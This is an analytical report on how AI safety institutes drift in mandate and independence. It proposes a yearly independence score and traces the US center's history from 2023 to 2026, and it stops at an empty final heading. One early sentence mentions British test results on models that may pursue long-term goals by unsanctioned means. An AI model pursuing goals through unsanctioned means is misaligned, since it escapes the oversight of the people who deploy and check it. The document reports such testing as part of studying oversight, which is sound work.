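# Predicting how AI safety institutions drift in mandate and independence

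## AI safety institutions and what it means for them to drift

AI safety institutions are organizations that test advanced AI systems, set standards for them or check on the companies that build them. Nearly all are young. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States announced its own center, inside the Commerce Department, the same month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides Britain that now have a similar body.

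People already base arguments and policies on the findings of AI safety institutions. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which the law scholar Kevin Frazier cites British test results, on models that may pursue long-term goals by unsanctioned means, to argue that present safeguards fall short. A law based on such results could easily still be in force in 2040. Forecasting is useful because the institution that produced them might by then have a different director, budget and idea of its job.

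Old institutions rarely keep their original form. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) opens with the British House of Lords, which grew out of informal talks between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. The Labour Party wanted to abolish it but never did. Instead, successive governments cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the twentieth century.

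### The bodies and their work

Government institutes, such as the British and American ones, employ researchers to test models and advise ministers, but they generally have no power to ban or fine. Statutory regulators have legal powers. For example, the EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, and a company that refuses to give it information risks a fine. Nonprofit evaluators work by agreement with developers. One of them, METR, a research group in California, measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can finish by itself. Developers also form industry consortia. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices and which has no authority to punish members.

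A self-regulatory organization, which an industry runs or pays for and which sets and enforces rules for its own members, would have that authority. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency. AI has no equivalent yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, and The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create one that circulated inside the administration and then stalled. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would accept such a body only as one part of AI regulation.

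Much of this work depends on *evaluations*, which are structured attempts to find out what harm an AI model could or would do. Testers might give a model access to a copy of a company's network and count the machines it breaks into. They might also ask it the questions a would-be bioweapon maker would ask and have biologists grade the answers. Unless testers try hard to draw out harmful behavior, a reassuring result is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

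ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. AI is harder to test because an unreleased model exists only on its maker's computers, while anyone can buy a car. Unlike a car, an AI system may also change after it passes a test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) lists the problem this creates for one-off certificates among the field's open questions.

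*Pre-deployment access* matters because it lets an evaluator test a model before its release, when a bad result can still delay or change the product. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies grant it at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Under the Hassabis proposal, developers would hand over models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The British institute has no legal power to demand access, and it went without access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked companies to hold back new models.

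### Mandate and independence

A body's *mandate* is its job, as set out in law, founding documents or ministers' instructions. Its *independence* is its freedom from outside control while it does that job. Either can change without the other. A minister could triple an institute's tasks and leave it free to publish whatever it finds, or keep its tasks the same but insist on reading every report before it is published.

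Institutions can also have *formal independence*, which is protection by law or charter, such as a rule that ministers cannot dismiss the director at will. *De facto independence* is how far the institution actually decides, publishes and hires without outside control. The evidence is mixed on whether formal independence predicts de facto independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compares the two for 16 European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition. Regulators with more formal independence were slightly more independent from politicians in practice, but the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Germany's finance regulator had more independence in practice than on paper, while Sweden's had a lot on paper and seemingly little in practice.

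That estimate rests on only sixteen cases, though, and its margin of error is wide enough to include both no effect and a one-for-one effect. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied agencies in seventeen Western European countries, using turnover among chief executives as a sign of political control. They found that formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence. The rule of law and the number of political players who must consent to a decision also mattered. A statute probably helps, then, but a forecaster still has to check what happens in practice.

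Companies as well as politicians can control an AI safety institution from outside. Politicians appoint its leaders and fund it, while companies have the data, the expertise and often the next job its staff want. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007) suggested that these pressures partly offset each other, so an agency with little independence from politicians tends to have more from industry. If that holds for AI, it is worth looking closely at who provides the models that a nonprofit tests when it keeps its distance from every government.

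### Four fears

Most worries about these bodies come under four names. The examples here are hypothetical.

*Mission creep* happens when an institution takes on tasks beyond its original mandate, which may eventually displace that mandate. For example, a testing institute of sixty people might agree to vet the chatbots that ministries buy, and then to train school inspectors. Each step could look reasonable, but after four years only nine people might still be working on dangerous capabilities.

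*Politicization* means that elected leaders or their appointees come to control a body's staff, agenda or findings. For example, a director might report that a favored company's model is good at hacking into power stations, and the minister's office might delay the report until after the election. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes national politicians in Europe who created independent agencies and then began to politicize them.

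In *hollowing out*, an institution keeps its formal mandate but loses money, staff, expertise or access. For example, an institute might still have a duty to test every major model after its dozen best engineers have left for jobs that pay three times as much. The remaining staff then copy the companies' own figures.

An institution is *captured* when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check, against its public purpose. For example, an evaluator with three big clients might drop a test that two of them keep failing and call the change an improvement in method. Capture can happen without bribery, and even when board seats are reserved for the public. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones, but a Council on Foreign Relations article still reports concern about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest pull the board away from public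 priorities.

### How the rules change

Those names describe where a body ends up, and political scientists have separate terms for how it gets there. In their *Introduction* to a 2005 book on rich economies, Streeck and Thelen complained that scholars tended to understate institutional change or to classify all of it as minor adjustment. They helped develop a set of types of change that Mahoney and Thelen later defined by what happens to the rules.

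| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | Mahoney and Thelen's case | Hypothetical AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules go on top of the old ones or beside them | A voucher option joins a system of neighborhood schools | A testing institute gains a second duty, to promote AI exports |
| Conversion | The rules stay, and people put them to a new use | The YMCA moves from a religious mission to community work | Officials start to read "security testing" as the testing of foreign models only |
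| Drift | The rules stay, and a changed world alters their effect | Japanese parliamentary seats stay put while voters move to the cities | A duty to test chatbots stays while companies switch to selling agents |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Market institutions gradually overtake state ones in China and Cuba | Companies take their models to a new industry body and stop sending them to the institute |

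Mahoney and Thelen also offer a way to guess which kind of change to expect. It depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can veto changes, and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation. If defenders have strong veto power, reformers cannot remove the old rules, so they add new ones (layering) or, if the rules are loose, let them become outdated (drift). If that power is weak, reformers tend to replace tight rules outright and reinterpret loose ones to serve new purposes (conversion).

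Most government AI institutes seem to have weak defenders and loose rules. Their mandates rest largely on ministers' announcements and voluntary agreements, which a new minister can quickly reinterpret, so conversion is the natural guess for them. The EU AI Office is better protected because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so the scheme suggests layering or drift.

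"Drift" has a much narrower meaning in that table than in everyday use. When people ask whether an AI safety institute will drift, they mean any lasting movement of its mandate or independence away from where it began, which would include all four kinds of change. The narrow sense comes from Hacker (2004), *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, which explains why American social programs protected people less and less even though their rules had survived decades of attack mostly intact. The programs had not adapted to changes in the risks that families faced, and opponents of a larger welfare state could block updates without having to repeal anything.

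The simplest case of drift is a minimum wage with no link to prices, since the law stays the same while the wage buys less every year. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives an example closer to AI testing, in which a regulator's number of inspectors fails to keep up with the activity it inspects. To use made-up figures, if an institute has 40 testers and ten models a year deserve a full evaluation, it has four testers per model. If the number of models rises to 80 and the budget holds steady, it has half a tester per model. The institute can then no longer do its job, even though its mandate, staff and legal position are unchanged and nobody has acted to weaken it.

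Scholars disagree about whether this kind of drift has to be deliberate. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* traces how Hacker's definition narrowed until a later version, written with Paul Pierson and Thelen, required that someone hold the rules constant on purpose. The paper argues against this requirement on the ground that drift can occur without any blocked attempt to reverse it. The looser definition is more useful for forecasting because a forecaster can count testers and models without knowing anyone's motives, which are hard to observe.

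### When change is a loss

As the inspectors example shows, an institution can fail by not changing. An institute that ran only the tests it opened with in 2023 would be faithful to its founders but of little use, because once every model scores near the top of a benchmark, the score no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.

Healthy institutions widen and rewrite their mandates to some extent, which makes harmful drift hard to identify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic industry of firms that check AI systems. They acknowledge that this would go beyond its present remit and require a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, and would keep it out of funding research and putting AI into public services. Someone who holds the institute to its original job could call this plan mission creep,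 while the plan's advocates would call it adaptation.

People disagree about the standard for measuring drift. One candidate is the founding text, which is at least written down, but using it leads to odd conclusions. Congress created the American Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 as a compromise, and made it weak more or less deliberately. Its officials worked with civil rights groups and the courts to build what Mahoney and Thelen describe as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. That is a large departure from the founding text, yet many people would call it a triumph if they judged it by the aim of ending discrimination at work, though opponents of affirmative action would disagree.

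Another possible standard for judging drift is what the elected government currently wants. The testers are unelected, and a government that openly gives an institute a new task is acting within its rights. But an obedient institute would always meet this standard, even if it obeyed an order to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

A better standard for testing bodies is public purpose, meaning whether the body can still discover that an AI system is dangerous and tell someone able to act on it, even when the news is unwelcome to its funders or to the company. By this standard, a wider mandate is a loss only if the original testing suffers, and a narrower one might even be a gain. Unpublished findings are harder to judge, because some findings about cyberattacks or pathogens ought to stay secret. A body that sends those to a legislature's intelligence committee has not failed in the same way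 as a body whose findings never get past a press office.

The forecaster has to choose the standard for judging a change before it happens. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* points out that people caught up in drift may resist it or put up with it, but they may also change their beliefs about what their interests are. Staff who have lived through a conversion often think of the new job as the real one, so if they write the standard afterward, they will probably conclude that nothing was lost.

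It also helps to separate predicting a change from judging whether it is good. ABC News reports that the American center now answers informally to a White House office, which critics see as a step toward politicization and others see as a route to more prominence and perhaps more money. Forecasters who disagree about this could still agree on how likely the arrangement is to last until 2030, and on what would count as evidence against the optimistic view, such as a damaging test result that never reaches Congress.

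## Measuring an institution's mandate and independence

A forecaster needs a scale that different people know how to apply, and needs to score an institute on it every year, including years when nothing seems to happen. Two people could use the scale to check a forecast that the institute will score 4 or lower in 2036, but they could honestly disagree about whether it had "lost its independence" by then.

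The yearly record consists of an *independence score* and a *mandate code*. The score is the sum of five indicators, each rated 0, 1 or 2, so it ranges from 0 to 10. The code labels how the institute's present job compares with its original one.

### The independence score

The coder picks a date, such as December 31, gathers the documents in force on that day and scores each indicator from them. In the table, an "outsider" is any minister, official or company outside the body.

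| Indicator | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A minister or company created the body and can undo it alone | A statute or charter creates it, but an outsider can direct its work | A statute or charter sets its tasks and bars outsiders from directing its work | Statutes, charters, executive orders |
| Appointments | An outsider can dismiss the head at will, or forced one out that year | Outsiders can dismiss the head only for cause, but the term is no longer than an electoral cycle | The same protection, with a longer fixed term | Appointment notices, contracts, resignation letters |
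| Money | One funder decides the amount each year | Funding runs for several years, or no funder supplies more than half | The law fixes the income, or an endowment covers the work | Budget lines, accounts, grant agreements |
| Access to models | The body sees only what the public can use | Developers grant pre-deployment access voluntarily and can withdraw it | The body has a binding right to pre-deployment access and used it that year | Access agreements, evaluation reports |
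| Freedom to publish | The body publishes no results on named models, or an outsider approves every report | It publishes results, but an outsider can delay or cut them | It decides what to publish, with written exceptions for dangerous details | Publication lists, non-disclosure agreements, the reports themselves |

The cut-offs are conventions. Another forecaster could reasonably draw them elsewhere, as long as they then stay put.

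The appointments row takes the most investigation, because a coder who looks only for dismissals will miss nearly all the departures that happen for political reasons. Hanretty and Koop collected cases of European agency heads who lost their jobs for political reasons and found few clear dismissals. Most heads left before anyone dismissed them. In by far the largest group, the government declined to reappoint someone because it wanted to set its own direction. In another case, a head of the Danish environment agency resigned two years after a center-right government took office, believing that it intended to underfund environmental work.

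Suppose an institute scores 0 for legal basis, 0 for appointments, 1 for money, 1 for access and 2 for freedom to publish, a total of 4. A new minister then insists on approving every report, so the last indicator drops to 0 and the total to 2. A workable rule is to call this drift if the total has moved by at least two points and the change still holds at the next yearly count. The two points and the extra year are assumptions, chosen to exclude brief disputes. If developers withheld their models for a month in spring and then restored access, the December score would not change, but the coder should log the episode in case it is the first of several.

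Opposite changes can also cancel out in the total. If the same institute gained a strong statute in the year it lost control of its reports, it would still score 4, so the coder should always publish the five separate scores beside the total.

### The mandate code

The coder measures the mandate by splitting the founding and current mission statements into tasks and comparing them. The mandate is coded *kept* if the tasks match, *widened* if all the old tasks remain and there are new ones, *narrowed* if some are gone and none were added, and *replaced* if another task has taken the place of the main one. Swapping one minor task for another still counts as *kept*. The coder has to name the main task in the first year, because by the tenth year people will disagree about what it was.

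For example, suppose an institute is set up to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and advise ministers on the results. In its third year it is also required to help domestic companies sell AI abroad, and the code becomes "widened". In its seventh year the testing duty disappears from its mission statement, and the code becomes "replaced".

Coders should always compare an institution's present statement with its founding one. If they compare each year's statement with the previous year's, they may find a small, harmless edit every time and write "kept" ten times in a row, even though the tenth statement has nothing in common with the original.

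The code depends on official wording, so it cannot capture a case in which the number of models outgrows a fixed staff of testers. The independence score may not change either. The record should also include the number of staff and the number of models tested.

### Older scales

Economists have measured central bank independence for decades because they wanted to know whether independent banks kept inflation lower. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored 16 features of central bank laws from 0 to 1 in up to 72 countries, separately for each of four periods between 1950 and 1989. The scores are based only on the written law.

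West Germany in the 1980s shows how the index works. The governor's legal term was over eight years (1.00). A council drawn from the bank, the government and the legislature appointed the governor (0.75). The law had no provision for dismissal (1.00), but also no rule against holding another government post (0.00). These four scores average 0.6875. The governor's part has a weight of 0.20, so it adds 0.1375 to the index. The other parts work in much the same way, though some of their features count for more than others.

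| Part of the index | Weight | West Germany, score | West Germany, contribution | Argentina, score | Argentina, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's term, appointment, dismissal, other posts | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.138 | 0.58 | 0.117 |
| Control of monetary policy | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| Priority of stable prices in the law | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.307 | 0.42 | 0.211 |
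| Total | 1.00 | | 0.695 | | 0.400 |

The published figures are 0.69 and 0.40. On paper, then, Argentina's governor was nearly as secure as West Germany's. In practice, Argentine governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Their legal term was four years, but between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about one year on average. West Germany changed its governor about once a decade.

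Argentina was an extreme case, but across all the countries, the rank correlation between the legal index and the actual turnover of governors was zero. A model using the governor's legal term and the period accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in turnover. Turnover is also an imperfect measure because, as Cukierman and colleagues admit, an obedient governor may stay for a very long time.

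*A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), criticizes the way the old index gives partial credit. Under that index, a bank earns 0.15 of the 0.20 points available for the governor if its own board appoints a governor for ten years who cannot hold another government post. It earns those points even if the government can dismiss the governor at any time without cause. The paper's replacement index has ten yes-or-no items, weighted using a survey of officials at 87 central banks. The appointments indicator for AI bodies borrows the yes-or-no scoring, so a ten-year term scores 0 if a minister can end it at will.

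They also rightly call the old weights arbitrary. But the choice of weights may make little difference, since Cukierman's team found that weighting everything equally produced a very similar index. This gives some support for using a scale that counts its five indicators equally.

Gaps in the evidence are a bigger problem for AI bodies than for central banks, whose laws are public. Cukierman's team dealt with a missing item by spreading its weight over the others, which assumes that the missing item resembles the known ones. That assumption is poor for access agreements, which often come with non-disclosure terms and may be secret because they are weak. It is safer to mark the indicator "unknown" and give a range. If the other four add up to 4, the total score is 4 to 6.

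Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adapted the central bank approach to regulators of electricity, telecoms, finance, competition, medicines, food and the environment. His index averages five equally weighted parts: the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, finances and organization, and powers. It covers 106 cases in 17 countries, using data from questionnaires sent to officials. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself.

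Gilardi gives a regulator full marks for its source of income if it is funded by industry fees and none if it is funded by the government. This makes sense for measuring independence from politicians, but it would mislead a forecaster of AI bodies, because an evaluator funded by three developers depends on those developers. This report's money indicator therefore treats dependence on companies the same as dependence on ministers. A compulsory levy can score 2, because companies cannot stop paying when they dislike a result.

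Some legal provisions are better indicators of independence than others. *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence* (Hanretty and Koop, 2011) uses data on 175 regulators worldwide to test which provisions reflect independence, treating it as a hidden trait, as examiners treat ability. Who appoints the head was a poor indicator, so Hanretty and Koop dropped it. They kept the source of funding, but it barely distinguished strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones. For this reason, the appointments indicator here covers only terms and dismissal, and funding has its own row.

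Another approach is to survey people who know the agencies. Clinton and Lewis (2008) did this for 82 American executive agencies in *Expert Opinion, Agency Characteristics, and Agency Preferences*. In 2006 they wrote to 37 academics, journalists and think-tank experts, and 23 replied (*Codebook for the Clinton-Lewis PA data*, 2018). Each expert marked whether an agency's views slanted liberal, slanted conservative or did neither consistently, or ticked "don't know".

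This measures political slant, not independence. An agency could lean left because its staff do, or because a president ordered it to. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) comes closer to measuring de facto independence, since it surveyed federal executives about how much influence the White House and Congress had over their agencies' policies. The 2006 survey is also poorly suited to tracking drift because it collected only one rating for each agency that existed between 1988 and 2005. An agency that moved halfway through that period would look the same as one that had always been in the middle.

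### Does the law predict practice?

Legal basis is the easiest indicator to score, and scholars disagree about how much it is worth.

Maggetti compared 16 European regulators using fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in sets such as "formally independent" and "independent in practice". Formal independence is necessary for independence in practice if no agency scores higher in practice than on paper, and sufficient if no agency scores higher on paper than in practice. A hypothetical agency with 0.4 on paper and 0.8 in practice would be evidence against necessity, and one with 0.8 on paper and 0.3 in practice would be evidence against sufficiency. Researchers usually tolerate a few such exceptions, but Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient.

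Gilardi and Maggetti list the components of the measure of independence in practice, which include partisan nominations, outside influence on budgets, contacts with politicians and companies, and the movement of staff between regulator and industry. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, as did agencies with strong legal protection in countries where many political players must consent to a decision. Legal protection seemed to matter only in combination with other factors.

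Hanretty and Koop studied more agencies but used a much narrower measure. They traced 321 chief executives at 87 regulators and computed two figures for each agency: how often its head changed, and what share of changes of government were followed by a new head within six months. They put both figures on a common scale, averaged them and treated low values as a sign of independence. They then ran a regression that accounted for differences between countries.

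Formal independence had a significant but modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.8. The rule of law had a much larger effect. By the study's estimate, Greece's financial regulator would become as independent as Germany's only if Greece matched Norway on the rule of law and also gave the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample.

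The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Hanretty and Koop's data, the correlation between independence in law and independence in practice is near zero (0.03), and the law's effect appears only after they adjust for the rule of law and the number of political players. This may be because, as Gilardi found, regulators had weaker legal protection in countries with many such players, where politicians find it hard to interfere anyway. Such regulators can look independent despite weak legal protection, which would hide the law's effect in a simple comparison.

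Their result is also somewhat fragile, because the law's effect was no longer statistically significant when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government. The study gives each agency one figure for its whole life, so it cannot show whether a good statute keeps an agency independent over time, which is what forecasters most want to know. They also found no significant effect of age on independence, contrary to Maggetti, so it would be unwise to assume that AI institutes will become more independent as they get older.

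Hanretty and Koop's result is a reason to give the statute some weight, but Maggetti's is a reason never to substitute it for the other evidence. Two points out of ten seems about right. A cautious forecaster can also recalculate the total with legal basis counted double and then with it left out. If the forecast flips, it depends too heavily on the unsettled question of how much weight the statute deserves.

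*Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) found that, in a sample of 30 rich countries, competition authorities with more formal independence did better work. This gives some further support for measuring independence by what the law says.

An institution's independence also depends on who can enforce the law that protects it. Rangoni and Thatcher found that EU legislation, backed by the European Commission and Court, limited how far national politicians could take powers back from regulators, even where those politicians were interfering more. American agencies have no comparable outside protection. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* describes a Trump administration order directing the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's goals. A coder should score an agency's legal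 position as it stands after such an order, even if the founding statute gave it more independence.

### How coding goes wrong

A new name does not by itself show that an institution's mandate has changed. To judge whether Britain's switch from "Safety" to "Security" changed its institute's mandate, a coder has to compare the institute's task lists from before and after the switch. It is easier to miss a change in mandate when the name stays the same, because institutes rarely announce that they have stopped doing much of their work.

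Coders also score institutions by reputation. For example, a coder may give an institute 2 for freedom to publish because a famous scientist runs it and journalists call it "the independent watchdog", without having seen the agreement that lets developers strike out paragraphs. To prevent this, every score must cite a dated document and the sentence in it that supports the score. If no such sentence exists, the entry is "unknown".

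Hindsight biases scores when a coder fills in several past years at once. A coder who knows that an institute closed in 2031 will see signs of trouble in 2028 that looked like ordinary budget haggling at the time. The record will then seem to show that low scores predict closure, when the coder's knowledge of the closure produced the low scores. To avoid this, the coder should use only documents from before each cut-off date, and ideally someone else should gather them so that the coder does not know what happened next.

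Counting an institute's reports without reading them can give a misleading measure of its freedom to publish. In an invented example, an institute publishes 5 reports in its first year, all with results for named models, and 20 in its fourth, all essays on method. Its output quadruples, but its score for freedom to publish falls from 2 to 0.

Rules fixed in advance help with all of these, and so does a second coder who works alone from the same documents. Hanretty and Koop rejected one well-known rule-of-law measure partly because its publisher gave no information on how far its coders agreed. Agreement is easy to report with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. If two coders give the same score on 80 percent of the indicators, and their scoring habits would produce 38 percent agreement by chance, kappa is (0.80 −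 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Reading the disagreements one by one can show whether the two coders keep disagreeing on the same indicator. If they do, its scoring rule is probably vague, and they should rewrite it and rescore all the years.

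## The American center for AI testing, 2023 to 2026

The American center has had three names and at least four heads since 2023, and it has never had a law of its own. It is a useful first test of the scale, though the result is a little awkward. The events of 2026 made headlines but barely changed the center's independence score, which was already very low.

### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 and 2024

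President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute. The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory more than a century old. NIST writes voluntary standards for companies, so the institute began with technical prestige but no power to compel anyone. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024.

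The institute got access to models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed on August 29, 2024, according to the timeline in EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, and in November the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Guardrails make a model refuse testers' more alarming requests, so testers learn little about how it could be misused. NIST also released the institute's first draft guidance for developers in 2024 and helped launch an international network of similar institutes.

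### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month. The institute continued to exist, but only at the Commerce Department's discretion. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" and listed its new tasks. Here is how that list compares with the strategy the institute published in May 2024.

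| Subject | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | Mostly security: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Develop and spread safety practices | Develop best practices for security and help industry write voluntary standards |
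| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rivals' models, including hidden flaws and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Build a network of institutes | Guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules |

The new center kept testing, guidance and the voluntary agreements with developers, which SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, lists among the center's tasks. The biggest changes are in the first and last rows. An office that is industry's point of contact and argues against foreign regulation on industry's behalf has more reason to care whether companies like it than an office that exists to advance safety science. That does not make its test results wrong, but it gives its superiors a ready argument for withholding embarrassing ones.

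The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CAISI to study Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". In November CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

### Two directors in one spring

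In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but Burns was out after four days. Accounts of the removal differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which the administration had labeled a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign.

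The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Raman was already reviewing candidates. In November, about sixteen weeks later, the center still had no permanent director.

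The center gained greater access to AI models under Fall. On May 5 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST (2026), developers often provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may help test them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section on these agreements from its website without explanation.

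### The June orders

Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that gave much of the government's testing policy to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers can then volunteer those models for review before release. The review window is up to 30 days, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft.

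A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes that report. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction partly because of concern about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people inside the administration thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

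The White House also began to decide directly which models the public could use. In June it had Anthropic shut off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called this the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to go offline.

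CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest for influence over the president among the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and CAISI had only a marginal role in the discussion.

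In July the administration began deciding which companies get early access to such models, according to a CNBC report described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the partners for their own restricted cybersecurity programs, but their partner lists now needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

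The rules for this testing are hard to inspect. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

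### What the center stopped publishing

The center published some of its work in the second half of 2026, so ABC News's report in November that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. On July 8 the center finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI (2026) reported that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The center's publication list also has an entry on the successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. In the autumn NIST listed new guidance from the center, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. The comment period on that draft runs to February 2027.

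The fullest report from after the pause, published on July 23, is on Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, which the center tested jointly with the British institute (CAISI, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

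This work is useful and critical of the model. But the model is Chinese, as are the others that the center reported on in July and August, and the text gives results for American models only as a group. The pause may have ended within weeks, or it may never have covered Chinese models. Either way, a reader in late 2026 could learn from the center how dangerous a Moonshot model was, but not how dangerous an OpenAI model was. In 2024, a reader could learn this about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

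Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to the pause on June 30 with a letter asking Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd based his request on competition, arguing that the center had publicly documented security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and that American businesses needed to know about them.

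Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, followed on August 13 with a letter asking Lutnick why the administration had removed Burns and Fall, taken down the agreements and blocked the reports. He requested answers by September 1. He treated Fall's exit as an ouster, which Commerce disputes. He also complained about the evaluations of Chinese models, which, according to press reports, no longer included the results on propaganda and censorship that the Action Plan had called for.

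### Super Intelligence

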